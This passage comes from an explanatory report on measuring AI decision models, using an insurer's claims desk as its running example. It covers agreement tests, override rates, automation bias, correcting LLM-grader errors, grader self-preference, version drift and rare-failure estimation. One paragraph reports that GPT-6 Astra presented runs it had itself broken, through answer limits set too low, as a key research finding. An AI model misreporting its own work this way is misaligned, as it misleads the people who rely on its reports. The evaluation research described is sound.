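The allowance causes a serious problem when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose again that the model approves everything, and that clerks B and C both approve 86 of the 100 claims, both refuse five and disagree on nine. The model and clerk A tie on those nine, because any decision matches exactly one of B and C. Clerk A refuses three of the 86, so the model does better than her on those three. She also refuses four of the five, so it does worse on those four. This makes ρᶠ 0.96 and ρʰ 0.97, and the gap of 0.01 is far below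 the allowance of 0.2. The model would therefore pass against clerk A, and probably against the others.

Calderon and colleagues recognise that unbalanced labels can distort their measures and propose a modification to handle them. The insurer could also run the test on 100 claims that other clerks had previously refused. Suppose clerks B and C both refuse 45 of these, and A also refuses 40 of those 45, while B and C both approve another 30, of which A refuses five. The approve-everything model does worse than A on 40 claims and better on five, so the gap is now 0.35 and the model fails the test.

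Even with balanced labels, the test measures how closely the model conforms to the group's view. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for decisions of this kind, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible score. If most clerks overlook the same forged invoices, a model that spots the forgeries will get a lower score for doing so. The test suits questions on which the group's view is the best available standard. For other questions, the insurer still needs outcomes or an assessor.

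For nine of the ten datasets in the experiments, at least one of six models passed, although sometimes only with worked examples in its instructions. Those models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now well out of date, so their pass rates are weak evidence about current models. Results also varied within tasks. When judging photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape, such as irregular borders. A single pass or fail for "claims" could hide a similar split between windscreen claims and water damage claims.

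The test needs a manageable number of labelled examples. With an ε of 0.2, the best model for each dataset usually started to pass before people had labelled 100 items. With an ε of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150, and on three datasets it never passed. The test is also harder to pass when people label inconsistently, because it is then harder to tell whether the model or a person agrees better with the other people. A failure may therefore be due to unclear guidelines rather than a bad model.

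In practice, a desk rarely has three clerks who have all decided the same claims. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to groups whose members vary from item to item. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human decisions on each, and replaces one of them with the model's. The model passes if the mixed group agrees about as well as the all-human group. About 100 items were again often enough. Models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. The claims desk could spread the work among all its clerks, but it would still need more than one human decision on each sampled claim.

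### Work that does not end in a yes or no

It is easy to check whether the model and a human made the same decision to approve or refuse. Letters explaining a refusal to a customer are harder to compare, because two good letters may not share a single sentence. For such work, the insurer can grade the model's output against the standard it sets for staff.

Epoch AI works this way. For its October 2026 tests, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

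Epoch graded the work with a rubric, a list of the things it would expect from an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of these items. Hong and colleagues stress that such a score still means a failed task, since Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. A simplified calculation shows why. If a task has ten necessary items and a model meets each with a probability of 65%, independently of the others, only about 1% of its outputs will meet all ten. Raising the probability to 90% would bring this to only about 35%.

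The mistakes could also be hard to notice. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, and 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who checked only whether the report was clear and well argued might have accepted that finding.

Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also did not meet the employee standard when Hong tested them on Epoch's work. An insurer that copies this method should not let the candidate model grade its own letters, because it might favour them.

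A few tasks with one attempt at each cannot give precise scores. If all 11 October tasks counted equally, turning one complete failure into a complete success would raise a model's average by nine points. The standard is also Epoch's own, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back. But this kind of grading let Epoch consider each type of work separately. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

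### What an override rate can hide

When clerks see the model's recommendation before deciding, the insurer can record how often they reject it. This override rate is easy to collect and put on a dashboard, but it doesn't replace an independent comparison, because a low rate may mean either that the model gives good advice or that the clerks have stopped checking it.

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its wrong recommendations that clerks reject, and *f* the share of its correct ones that they reject. Then

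override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

At one desk, the model is wrong on 3% of claims and the clerks catch every mistake without rejecting any good advice, so the override rate is 3% and the final decisions contain no errors. At another desk, the model is wrong on 10% of claims, and the clerks catch only a fifth of the mistakes and reject 1.1% of the good advice. The override rate is again 3%, but about 9% of the final decisions are wrong.

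To tell these desks apart, the insurer can have clerks record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. It can then see from the log who changed their mind, and review later whether the change was for the better. This takes longer than having clerks read the recommendation first, and it may work less well after a few months if clerks put less effort into the provisional decision because they know advice is coming. The insurer can also insert a few wrong recommendations and count how many the clerks reject, provided someone stops the resulting mistakes before they reach customers.

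### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it with the two-stage design. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. The important distinction was whether the percentage was above or below 25%.

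In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts changed their judgement to match the AI's. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7% (38/560). But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the experts must have followed misleading advice at a higher rate than that. An ordinary override log would have recorded all 67 changes as accepted advice.

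Time pressure left the 7% rate unchanged but seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger. This finding is tentative because the sample was too small for the planned statistical tests after the researchers filtered the data. It suggests that an insurer that only counts mistakes during a storm could underestimate the harm they cause if clerks begin to accept larger errors in the amounts.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, though this figure presumably refers to the odds. Incorrect advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were without advice. The average benefit of advice therefore depends on how often the model is wrong, so an insurer cannot assume it will get the same benefit as a trial that used a more accurate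 model.

Training and explanations seem to offer limited protection against bad model advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which erroneous model advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another study from the same summary, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

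People can also make too little use of good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2026 trial, working with AI did improve diagnosis, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but *AI Consilium* notes that the combination still did not reliably beat the AI alone. An insurer that measures only its model's accuracy could therefore overestimate how much the model's advice will help its clerks.

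*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised trials of this kind have used written cases or structured tasks. One exception, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, took place in live care. It compared the clinical notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot called PreA with notes from consultations without it. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence that wrong advice had no effect, because a comparison of whole groups could miss a few patients for whom the advice changed the decision. The comparison also does not show whether the chatbot's own assessments were better or worse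 than the doctors'.

A breast screening trial provides a stronger live test, though it used image-reading software instead of a language model. Sánchez reports that the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. They include cancers that screening missed, the equivalent of bad claims that both the clerk and the model approve. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the extra detections did not come with more missed cancers. If the insurer showed clerks the model's advice on a random half of claims, as in the Dane County bail study, it could compare later fraud findings between the two halves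 without analysing overrides.

### When the human standard moves

Clerks who work with the model for a year may decide claims differently than they did before they had it. If so, the standard the insurer measures the model against will have changed, even if the claims and the model have not.

Colonoscopy provides some evidence of this. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, using the software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews found that after clinics began using AI routinely, the detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

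A loss of skill or attention could explain the fall, but the study compared two periods without randomisation, so changes in patients or workload could also have contributed. Sánchez treats the result as a reason to investigate and says that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting such effects are. Spotting a small growth on a moving image is also very different from reading an insurance claim.

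Still, the insurer should consider this possibility when it interprets its own figures. Suppose agreement between clerks and the model rises from 90% to 95% after a year, with approval rates unchanged, so that kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.72. The model may have improved, the clerks may have learned from it, or the clerks may have started to miss the same things the model misses. In the last case, the model would appear to have improved even though the clerks' decisions had got worse.

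To find out, the insurer could have clerks decide a random sample of claims each month without the model's advice. An assessor would then judge these decisions, mixed with some from before the model arrived, without knowing which were which. Small changes would take time to detect, because establishing that the clerks' unaided error rate had risen from 7% to 9% would take at least 1,400 claims from each period. The older decisions must predate any advice from the model, so the insurer needs to save those files before it turns the recommendations on.

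## Estimating an error rate from graded samples

The senior assessor who settles disputed claims has no time to read 10,000 files a month. The insurer can find out how often the model is wrong by having her grade a random sample or by having a second language model grade every file. Suppose the supplier has improved the candidate model so that it now decides 1% of claims wrongly, but nobody at the desk knows that rate.

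The assessor grades 500 decisions picked at random and finds five wrong. Her estimate is 5/500, or 1%, with a standard error of

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ) = √(0.01 × 0.99 / 500) ≈ 0.44 percentage points

The textbook 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works poorly when the sample contains few errors. If she had found only one error, the interval would have extended below zero. Wilson's interval is a standard alternative that avoids this. For her actual sample, it runs from 0.4% to 2.3%, or 43 to 232 wrong decisions a month. Halving that range would take about four times as many graded claims.

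### When a model does the grading

A model can grade all 10,000 decisions overnight, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 3% of the correct ones.

| | Decision wrong | Decision correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 297 | 387 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,603 | 9,613 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 3.87% of decisions, nearly four times the true error rate, and only 23% of those flags are real errors. There are 99 correct decisions for every wrong one, so the grader's low false-flag rate still produces more false flags than true ones. The flag count therefore changes little when the model improves: if the supplier halved the model's error rate, flags would fall only from 387 to about 344 per 10,000 decisions.

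Grading more claims doesn't solve this, because the 95% interval for the flag rate is already narrow, from 3.5% to 4.3%, and excludes the true error rate. Running the grader several times on each claim doesn't help either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that averaging repeated runs made scores more stable but no more accurate.

The bias is easy to remove if the insurer knows how often the grader is wrong. Let *e* be the true error rate, *s* the share of wrong decisions that the grader catches, *a* the share of correct decisions that it flags, and *f* the overall flag rate. Then

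*f* = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *a*

and solving for *e* gives

*e* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*) = (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 1%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They simulated a grader that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. Confidence intervals around the grader's raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

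The denominator, *s* − *a*, is called Youden's J and measures how well the grader separates wrong decisions from correct ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. The value of 0.87 here may be optimistic. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked each other's feedback on 366 faulty programs. Most accepted over 96% of the good feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the bad, which gives a J of about 0.2. Newer models may do better, but the insurer should measure its own grader before relying on it.

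The same arithmetic applies to human assessors. Suppose the true error rate is 1%, and the assessor catches every wrong decision but also marks 1% of the correct ones as wrong. She will report an error rate of about 2%. This could easily happen, given how often experts disagree, and the correction would not fix it because it treats her labels as the truth.

False flags matter even more at the rates in OpenAI's replay study, where many behaviours occurred in fewer than 20 of every 100,000 answers. A grader that wrongly flagged one good answer in 10,000 would add ten to each of those counts. It would also make forecasts look more accurate than they were. If the true rates per 100,000 were 2 before release and 6 after, the measured rates would be 12 and 16, and a forecast that was off by a factor of 3 would seem to be off by a factor of only 1.3. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI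 had already validated. They acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect, but their rates do not include a correction of this kind.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The insurer's 3% false-flag rate is an estimate, based on decisions that the assessor has also judged. Suppose she confirmed that 200 decisions were correct, and the grader flagged six of them. The false-flag rate is then 3%, and the corrected error rate is 1%. If the grader had flagged four, the corrected error rate would be 2.1%, and if it had flagged eight, the result would be slightly below zero.

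Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate, which in the notation above is

Var(*e*) = [ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *e*)² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + *e*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* − *a*)²

Here *n* is the number of decisions the model grades, *m*₀ is the number of decisions humans have confirmed as correct, and *m*₁ is the number they have confirmed as wrong. With 10,000 graded decisions, 200 confirmed correct and 100 confirmed wrong, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from zero to 3.7%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate, so the assessor should spend most of her time on correct decisions. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten wrong decisions, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining checks between the two.

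Even with 2,000 decisions confirmed correct, the interval would run from nearly zero to about 2%. If the assessor had instead read 2,000 random decisions and counted the errors without the model grader, the interval would be narrower, at about 0.6% to 1.5%.

Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when correcting a model's grades beats human grading alone. The condition is most likely to hold when the grader is accurate and the true rate is near 50%. At a desk with a 1% error rate, a grader that catches 90% of errors would need a false-flag rate below about 0.7% to meet it. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough to beat human grading, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

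Another risk when comparing two models is that the insurer might measure the grader's mistakes on the old model's decisions and reuse those figures for the candidate. Suppose both models have a 1% error rate, but the grader flags 3% of the old model's correct decisions and only 2% of the candidate's, perhaps because the candidate's explanations are clearer. The candidate's flag rate is then 2.88%. Correcting it with the old 3% gives a negative error rate, so the candidate appears to make no mistakes.

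Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. A comparison that used the same grader error rates for both models identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting any corrected comparison. This requires human labels for both models, so much of the saving in human labeling is lost.

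### Using a few human labels to correct many model labels

The insurer can also combine the assessor's grades with the model's directly. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, a small set of human labels gives a noisy estimate, and a large set of model labels gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference uses the first to correct the second:

estimate = *h* + λ × (*F* − *F*ₕ)

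Here *h* is the error rate that people found in the labelled sample, *F* is the grader's flag rate on all the claims, and *F*ₕ is its flag rate on the labelled sample. The weight λ determines how much the grader's flag rates affect the estimate. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and added a way to tune λ in a 2024 version called PPI++.

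Suppose the assessor finds five errors in her 500 decisions, as before. The grader flags 20 of the same 500, or 4%, compared with 3.87% of all 10,000. Her sample therefore contained a slightly higher share of suspicious claims than the full set, so the method lowers her estimate. With λ at 1, the result is 1% + 3.87% − 4%, or 0.87%.

But with this grader, a λ of 1 raises the standard error from 0.44 to nearly 0.8 percentage points, because false flags add more noise than correct ones remove. The best weight here is about 0.22, which gives an estimate of 0.97% and a standard error of 0.40 points. The assessor's 500 labels then give about the same precision as 620 would without the grader. A well-chosen weight keeps a poor grader from doing much damage, but such a grader saves little work. If this grader's false-flag rate were 0.3% instead of 3%, the 500 labels would match the precision of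 nearly 1,400 without it.

Whether the insurer can reuse old labels depends on the method. Rogan and Gladen's correction requires the grader's catch rate and false-flag rate to stay the same, while prediction-powered inference requires the labelled claims to be a random sample of the traffic under study. Suppose the model's error rate rises from 1% in January to 3% in June, and the grader's flag rate rises to 5.61%. Using the grader's error rates from January, Rogan and Gladen's formula correctly gives 3%. Prediction-powered inference with January's labels and a weight of 0.22 gives only 1.4%, so an insurer using this method needs a fresh random sample every month.

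### Graders that favour their own family

A correction based on one model's outputs is especially risky if the grader is lenient towards related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on tasks where software can check each requirement, such as whether a program passes a test. When an output failed a requirement, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. The largest difference was for GPT-5 on programming problems, where it was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own outputs. Such mistakes were rare, though, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct.

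On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to ten points. Pombal and colleagues had no objective answers for HealthBench, so they used the majority vote of five graders as the standard. In their other tests, taking a majority vote reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

A grader's bias towards its own model family is hard to distinguish from a correct judgement that the family's work is good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing different graders' judgements of the same family's answers. Four families of open models compared pairs of answers, and each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's grader than from the others. Comparing how much each grader favoured its own family over its rivals would have made Qwen,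 the strongest family, look heavily biased and Yi, the weakest, look almost neutral.

Awuni and colleagues found a larger fault in the same experiment. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the winner changed in 55% of the pairs of verdicts. An insurer that asks a grader to choose between two refusal letters should show them in both orders. Grading each letter alone against a list of requirements avoids the problem.

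Graders do not always favour answers from their own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found favouritism in GPT and Claude graders but no family bias in Llama or Mistral ones. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded each other's answers against a fixed rubric. Luna's answers scored 1.3 points higher from their own family's grader, and Sonnet's scored 2.2 points lower. The study tested only one model per family, so it is weak evidence that rubrics prevent the bias, and Pombal and colleagues found the bias even with objective rubrics. It would be prudent for the insurer to choose a grader from a different family than the candidate model and to check it against human labels.

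### Graders that change between periods

Suppose an update raises the grader's false-flag rate from 3% to 4%. The claims model hasn't changed, but the flag rate rises to 4.86%. If the insurer still corrects with the old 3%, the estimated error rate rises from 1% to 2.1%.

Real updates can have much larger effects. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had language models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The share of papers rated worth accepting fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 between two Gemini models. Rerunning the same version on a sample of about two dozen papers changed the verdict on at most five.

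The two Claude versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 in a sample where their acceptance rates differed by 44 points, so the update had mostly changed the threshold for acceptance. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers did not eliminate the difference in acceptance rates. An insurer that sends the 200 most suspicious claims to a person might therefore notice little after such an update, while one that counts every claim above a fixed score could see its error rate jump.

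Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that newer versions graded research proposals more leniently in one of three open model families. The average score was also a poor guide to what had changed. Although 93% of the scores had the same value, 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% were different.

The usual way to detect a change in the grader is an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled cases that each version of the grader scores again. Because the cases and their labels stay the same, only a change in the grader can move those scores. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set to tell whether the product got worse or the grader changed. In all 60 test runs with a real version change, the method identified the grader as the cause. A common alternative is to check for a significant difference after every new result. This raised a false alarm in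 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each check is another chance to be wrong.

How many anchors are needed depends on the kind of score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, regrading 20 essays caught four of five version shifts, but those scores were on a long numerical scale. With yes-or-no verdicts on 20 correct claims, a rise in the false-flag rate from 3% to 4% would produce one extra flag every five rounds of testing. The claims desk would need hundreds of anchors to detect that rise. It would also have to replace some anchors when the rules change. After a court ruling on blocked drains, for example, a grader that correctly applied the new rule would disagree with the old labels and appear to have drifted.

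Keeping the old grader is the simplest solution while the provider still offers it. Otherwise the insurer can regrade old outputs with the new grader, as Williams and colleagues did when they recomputed GPT-5's test scores after OpenAI changed its graders.

### Reviewers whose standards shift as they read

People's grading standards can change too, sometimes within an afternoon. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people grade a model's attempts to pick out names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two people at first failed any list that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass lists that were mostly right. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*, and argued that people need criteria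 to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes and asked whether people were improving their standards or just fitting them to the outputs they saw. Language models that wrote grading criteria after seeing outputs did the same. The claims assessor's later grades will be better if she realises after 100 claims that she has overlooked a policy exclusion, but worse if she has merely become used to thin evidence of "reasonable care". Either way, the measured error rate would change partway through the sample for reasons unrelated to the model.

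She could grade a practice batch and then write down her criteria before starting the sample that counts. Mixing old and new claims in random order would keep a shift in her standards from looking like a change over time. Regrading a few early claims at the end would show whether her standards had shifted anyway.

### When the sample contains no failures

Suppose the assessor grades 300 decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 1%, so her result is still compatible with an error rate of 1%, or 100 wrong decisions a month. More generally, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after *n* cases with no errors is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 graded claims with no errors, which is every claim the desk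 handles in three months.

If the grader misses some errors, the limit rises to 3/(*n* × *s*), where *s* is again the share of errors that the grader catches. For 300 clean claims, the limit is 1.1% if the grader catches 90% of errors and 4% if it catches only a quarter.

Williams and colleagues needed a stricter version of this calculation for their prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misbehaviour above a certain rate. They had about 700,000 conversations. They assumed that their audit might overlook a behaviour that appeared only a few times, but would always find one that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new types and divided the 5% error allowance among them. Their detectable-incidence threshold is the rate θ at which

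P( fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 ) = 0.05 / 10

This gives a θ of 0.00286%, or about 20 expected occurrences. The rule of three would have given 0.0004%, so the extra caution raised the threshold almost sevenfold. Applying the same requirements to one month's 10,000 claims at the claims desk would give a threshold of about 0.2%, so a new kind of mistake could affect almost 20 claims a month and the audit might still miss it.

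The calculation assumes that the audit finds every behaviour that occurs more than ten times, and the evidence for this is one behaviour that the audit found in retrospect. If the audit recognised only half of all occurrences and still needed to notice ten, the threshold would double. If it could not recognise a certain kind of misbehaviour at all, it would miss it however many conversations it covered.

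### Oversampling the risky cases

Reading claims at random wastes most of the assessor's time when nearly all of them are fine. She could instead read all 387 claims that the model grader flagged, finding the 90 real errors, and then a random 500 of the 9,613 that it did not flag. If those 500 contain no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the error rate among unflagged claims, or 58 claims. The month's total is then between 90 and about 148, a much narrower range than the 43 to 232 from her original sample, though she has to read 887 claims instead of 500.

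As in the lottery for refused claims, she has to weight any error she finds among the 500 unflagged claims. Each one counts as about 19 errors, because she read only one in 19 of the unflagged claims. She can't skip this group, because it is the only place to find mistakes that the grader doesn't recognise.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same principle to a model's answers instead of its cases. A model may answer one request safely thousands of times and then produce something harmful. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer back:

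estimate = (1/*k*) Σ [ *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ) ] × *h*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of sampled answers, *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to answer *x*ᵢ, and *h* is 1 if a grader considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe model gives it once in 20. In 500 attempts the unsafe model produces it about 25 times. Each counts as 1/500 of a failure, so the total is about 0.05 failures in 500 attempts, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would have only a 5% chance of finding the answer at least once.

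In tests on small open models, the method produced estimates close to those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, so the supplier could use it but the insurer usually could not. It also works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. The tests covered single answers from models that do not reason at length, so the results may not hold for an agent handling a burst pipe.

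A low estimate for one request is also weak evidence that similar requests carry a low risk. Ordinary rewording changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The insurer would need estimates for many claims, worded as real customers word them.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Oversampling only works if there are some failures to count. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that have not yet occurred. They start from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it will produce a given behaviour. This probability is tiny for most requests, and the danger usually comes from the few requests where it is highest.

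The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of requests with a score above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here *a* and *b* are the line's slope and intercept. Extending the line predicts how risky the riskiest request will be in a larger set. For example, suppose the insurer runs 1,000 claims through the model many times each and finds that the riskiest 1% each have at least a one in 10,000 chance of triggering an unauthorised payment, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a one in 1,000 chance. A line through those two points predicts that the riskiest claim in 100,000, or ten months of traffic, will trigger an unauthorised payment about 2% of the time.

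Jones and colleagues tested this on automatically generated requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

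The forecast assumes that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution and that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones. Fraudsters who learn which claims the model pays would break the second assumption. The elicitation probabilities are also difficult to measure. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but ignores other ways of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues' sampling method measures these probabilities more completely. They used it to predict the worst risk in a set of unseen requests with good accuracy, but those requests were mostly rewordings of ones they had already tested.

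When an event is very rare, a simple count is almost always zero. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, such a count cannot distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from a far smaller one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by breaking a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplying their probabilities. The event it measures is the model ranking a particular word or word fragment first. A wrong claim decision can take many forms, so the insurer would first have to define the failure narrowly enough to calculate its probability.

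## Detecting changes in the incoming cases

The error rate the assessor found in January still holds in June only if the claims and their correct answers are much the same. She could grade a fresh sample every month, but 500 claims are too few to reveal a small rise in the error rate. Drift detectors either look for changes in the claims themselves, which the insurer already has, or follow the labels one by one as they arrive.

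### Input drift and concept drift

Let *x* be a claim file and *y* the correct decision on it. The probability of seeing a particular file with a particular correct decision is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y*|*x*)

Input drift is a change in P(*x*), as when a wet winter brings more water damage claims. Concept drift is a change in P(*y*|*x*), as in the court ruling on blocked drains. The files that arrive the day after the ruling look the same as before, and the model still refuses the blocked drain claims, so its refusal rate doesn't change. A detector that uses only the files and the model's outputs gets the same data whether refusal is right or wrong, so better statistics can't help. Customers who hear about the ruling may file more drain claims, but that signal is late and indirect.

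Some events change both the mix of incoming cases and how the features of a case relate to the correct decision. In a wave of fraud, more claims arrive without receipts, and a missing receipt becomes stronger evidence that a claim is fraudulent.

### The population stability index

The simplest detector compares the shares of different kinds of case. If *b*ₖ is the share of type *k* in a baseline period and *r*ₖ its recent share, the population stability index is

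PSI = Σ (*r*ₖ − *b*ₖ) × ln(*r*ₖ / *b*ₖ)

The index is zero when the shares are identical and grows with the difference between them. For a quantity such as the claim amount, analysts divide the values into bins, often ten. As a rule of thumb, they commonly treat an index below 0.1 as stable, though some teams raise an alarm only when it reaches 0.2.

Suppose the desk handles three types of claim, and a wet winter changes the mix:

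| Claim type | Share before | Share after | Contribution to index | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 1% |
| Theft | 30% | 30% | 0 | 2% |
| Water damage | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 10% |

The index is 0.063, which doesn't trigger an alarm. But the overall error rate has risen from 3.1% to 4.0%, or from 310 to 400 wrong decisions a month. The index doesn't reflect this because it doesn't measure how well the model handles each type of case.

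The index can also raise an alarm when the error rate has not changed. If the insurer starts selling bicycle cover and the shares become 26% windscreen, 57% theft and 17% water damage, the index is 0.34, far above either threshold. The error rate is still 3.1%, because the extra theft claims replaced both easier and harder ones.

An insurer with a recent error rate for each type can do better by multiplying each rate by that type's new share and adding the results to estimate the overall error rate. That gives 4.0% in the first case and 3.1% in the second, with no new labels. The estimate is right only if the error rate within each type has stayed the same, and often it hasn't. In the silent trial at Great Ormond Street, the changed mix of short and long stays explained only one or two points of a ten-point fall in accuracy.

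With small samples, chance can raise the index even when the incoming cases have not changed. If the baseline is large, the index then averages about (number of bins − 1) / (number of recent cases), or about 0.18 with ten bins and 50 cases. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from a census dataset without introducing any drift. With an alarm level of 0.2, the index gave a false alarm on all 30 days when batches had 50 cases, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than two with 200.

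### Tests for amounts and for text

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids the need for bins. It takes one numerical quantity, such as the claim amount, and for every value *z* compares the share of cases at or below *z* in the two periods:

*D* = max over *z* of | *F*₁(*z*) − *F*₂(*z*) |

If 70% of January's claims and 62% of June's were for £500 or less, *D* is at least 0.08. The test also gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed. With 10,000 claims in each month, a gap of about 1.9 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. With 200 in each, the gap must be nearly 14 points.

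This test is poor at detecting changes at the extremes, where the insurer may have the most money at stake. If claims above £20,000 double from 0.5% to 1% of the total, the gap there is only half a percentage point. But a general rise in repair prices could set off an alarm without making any decision harder.

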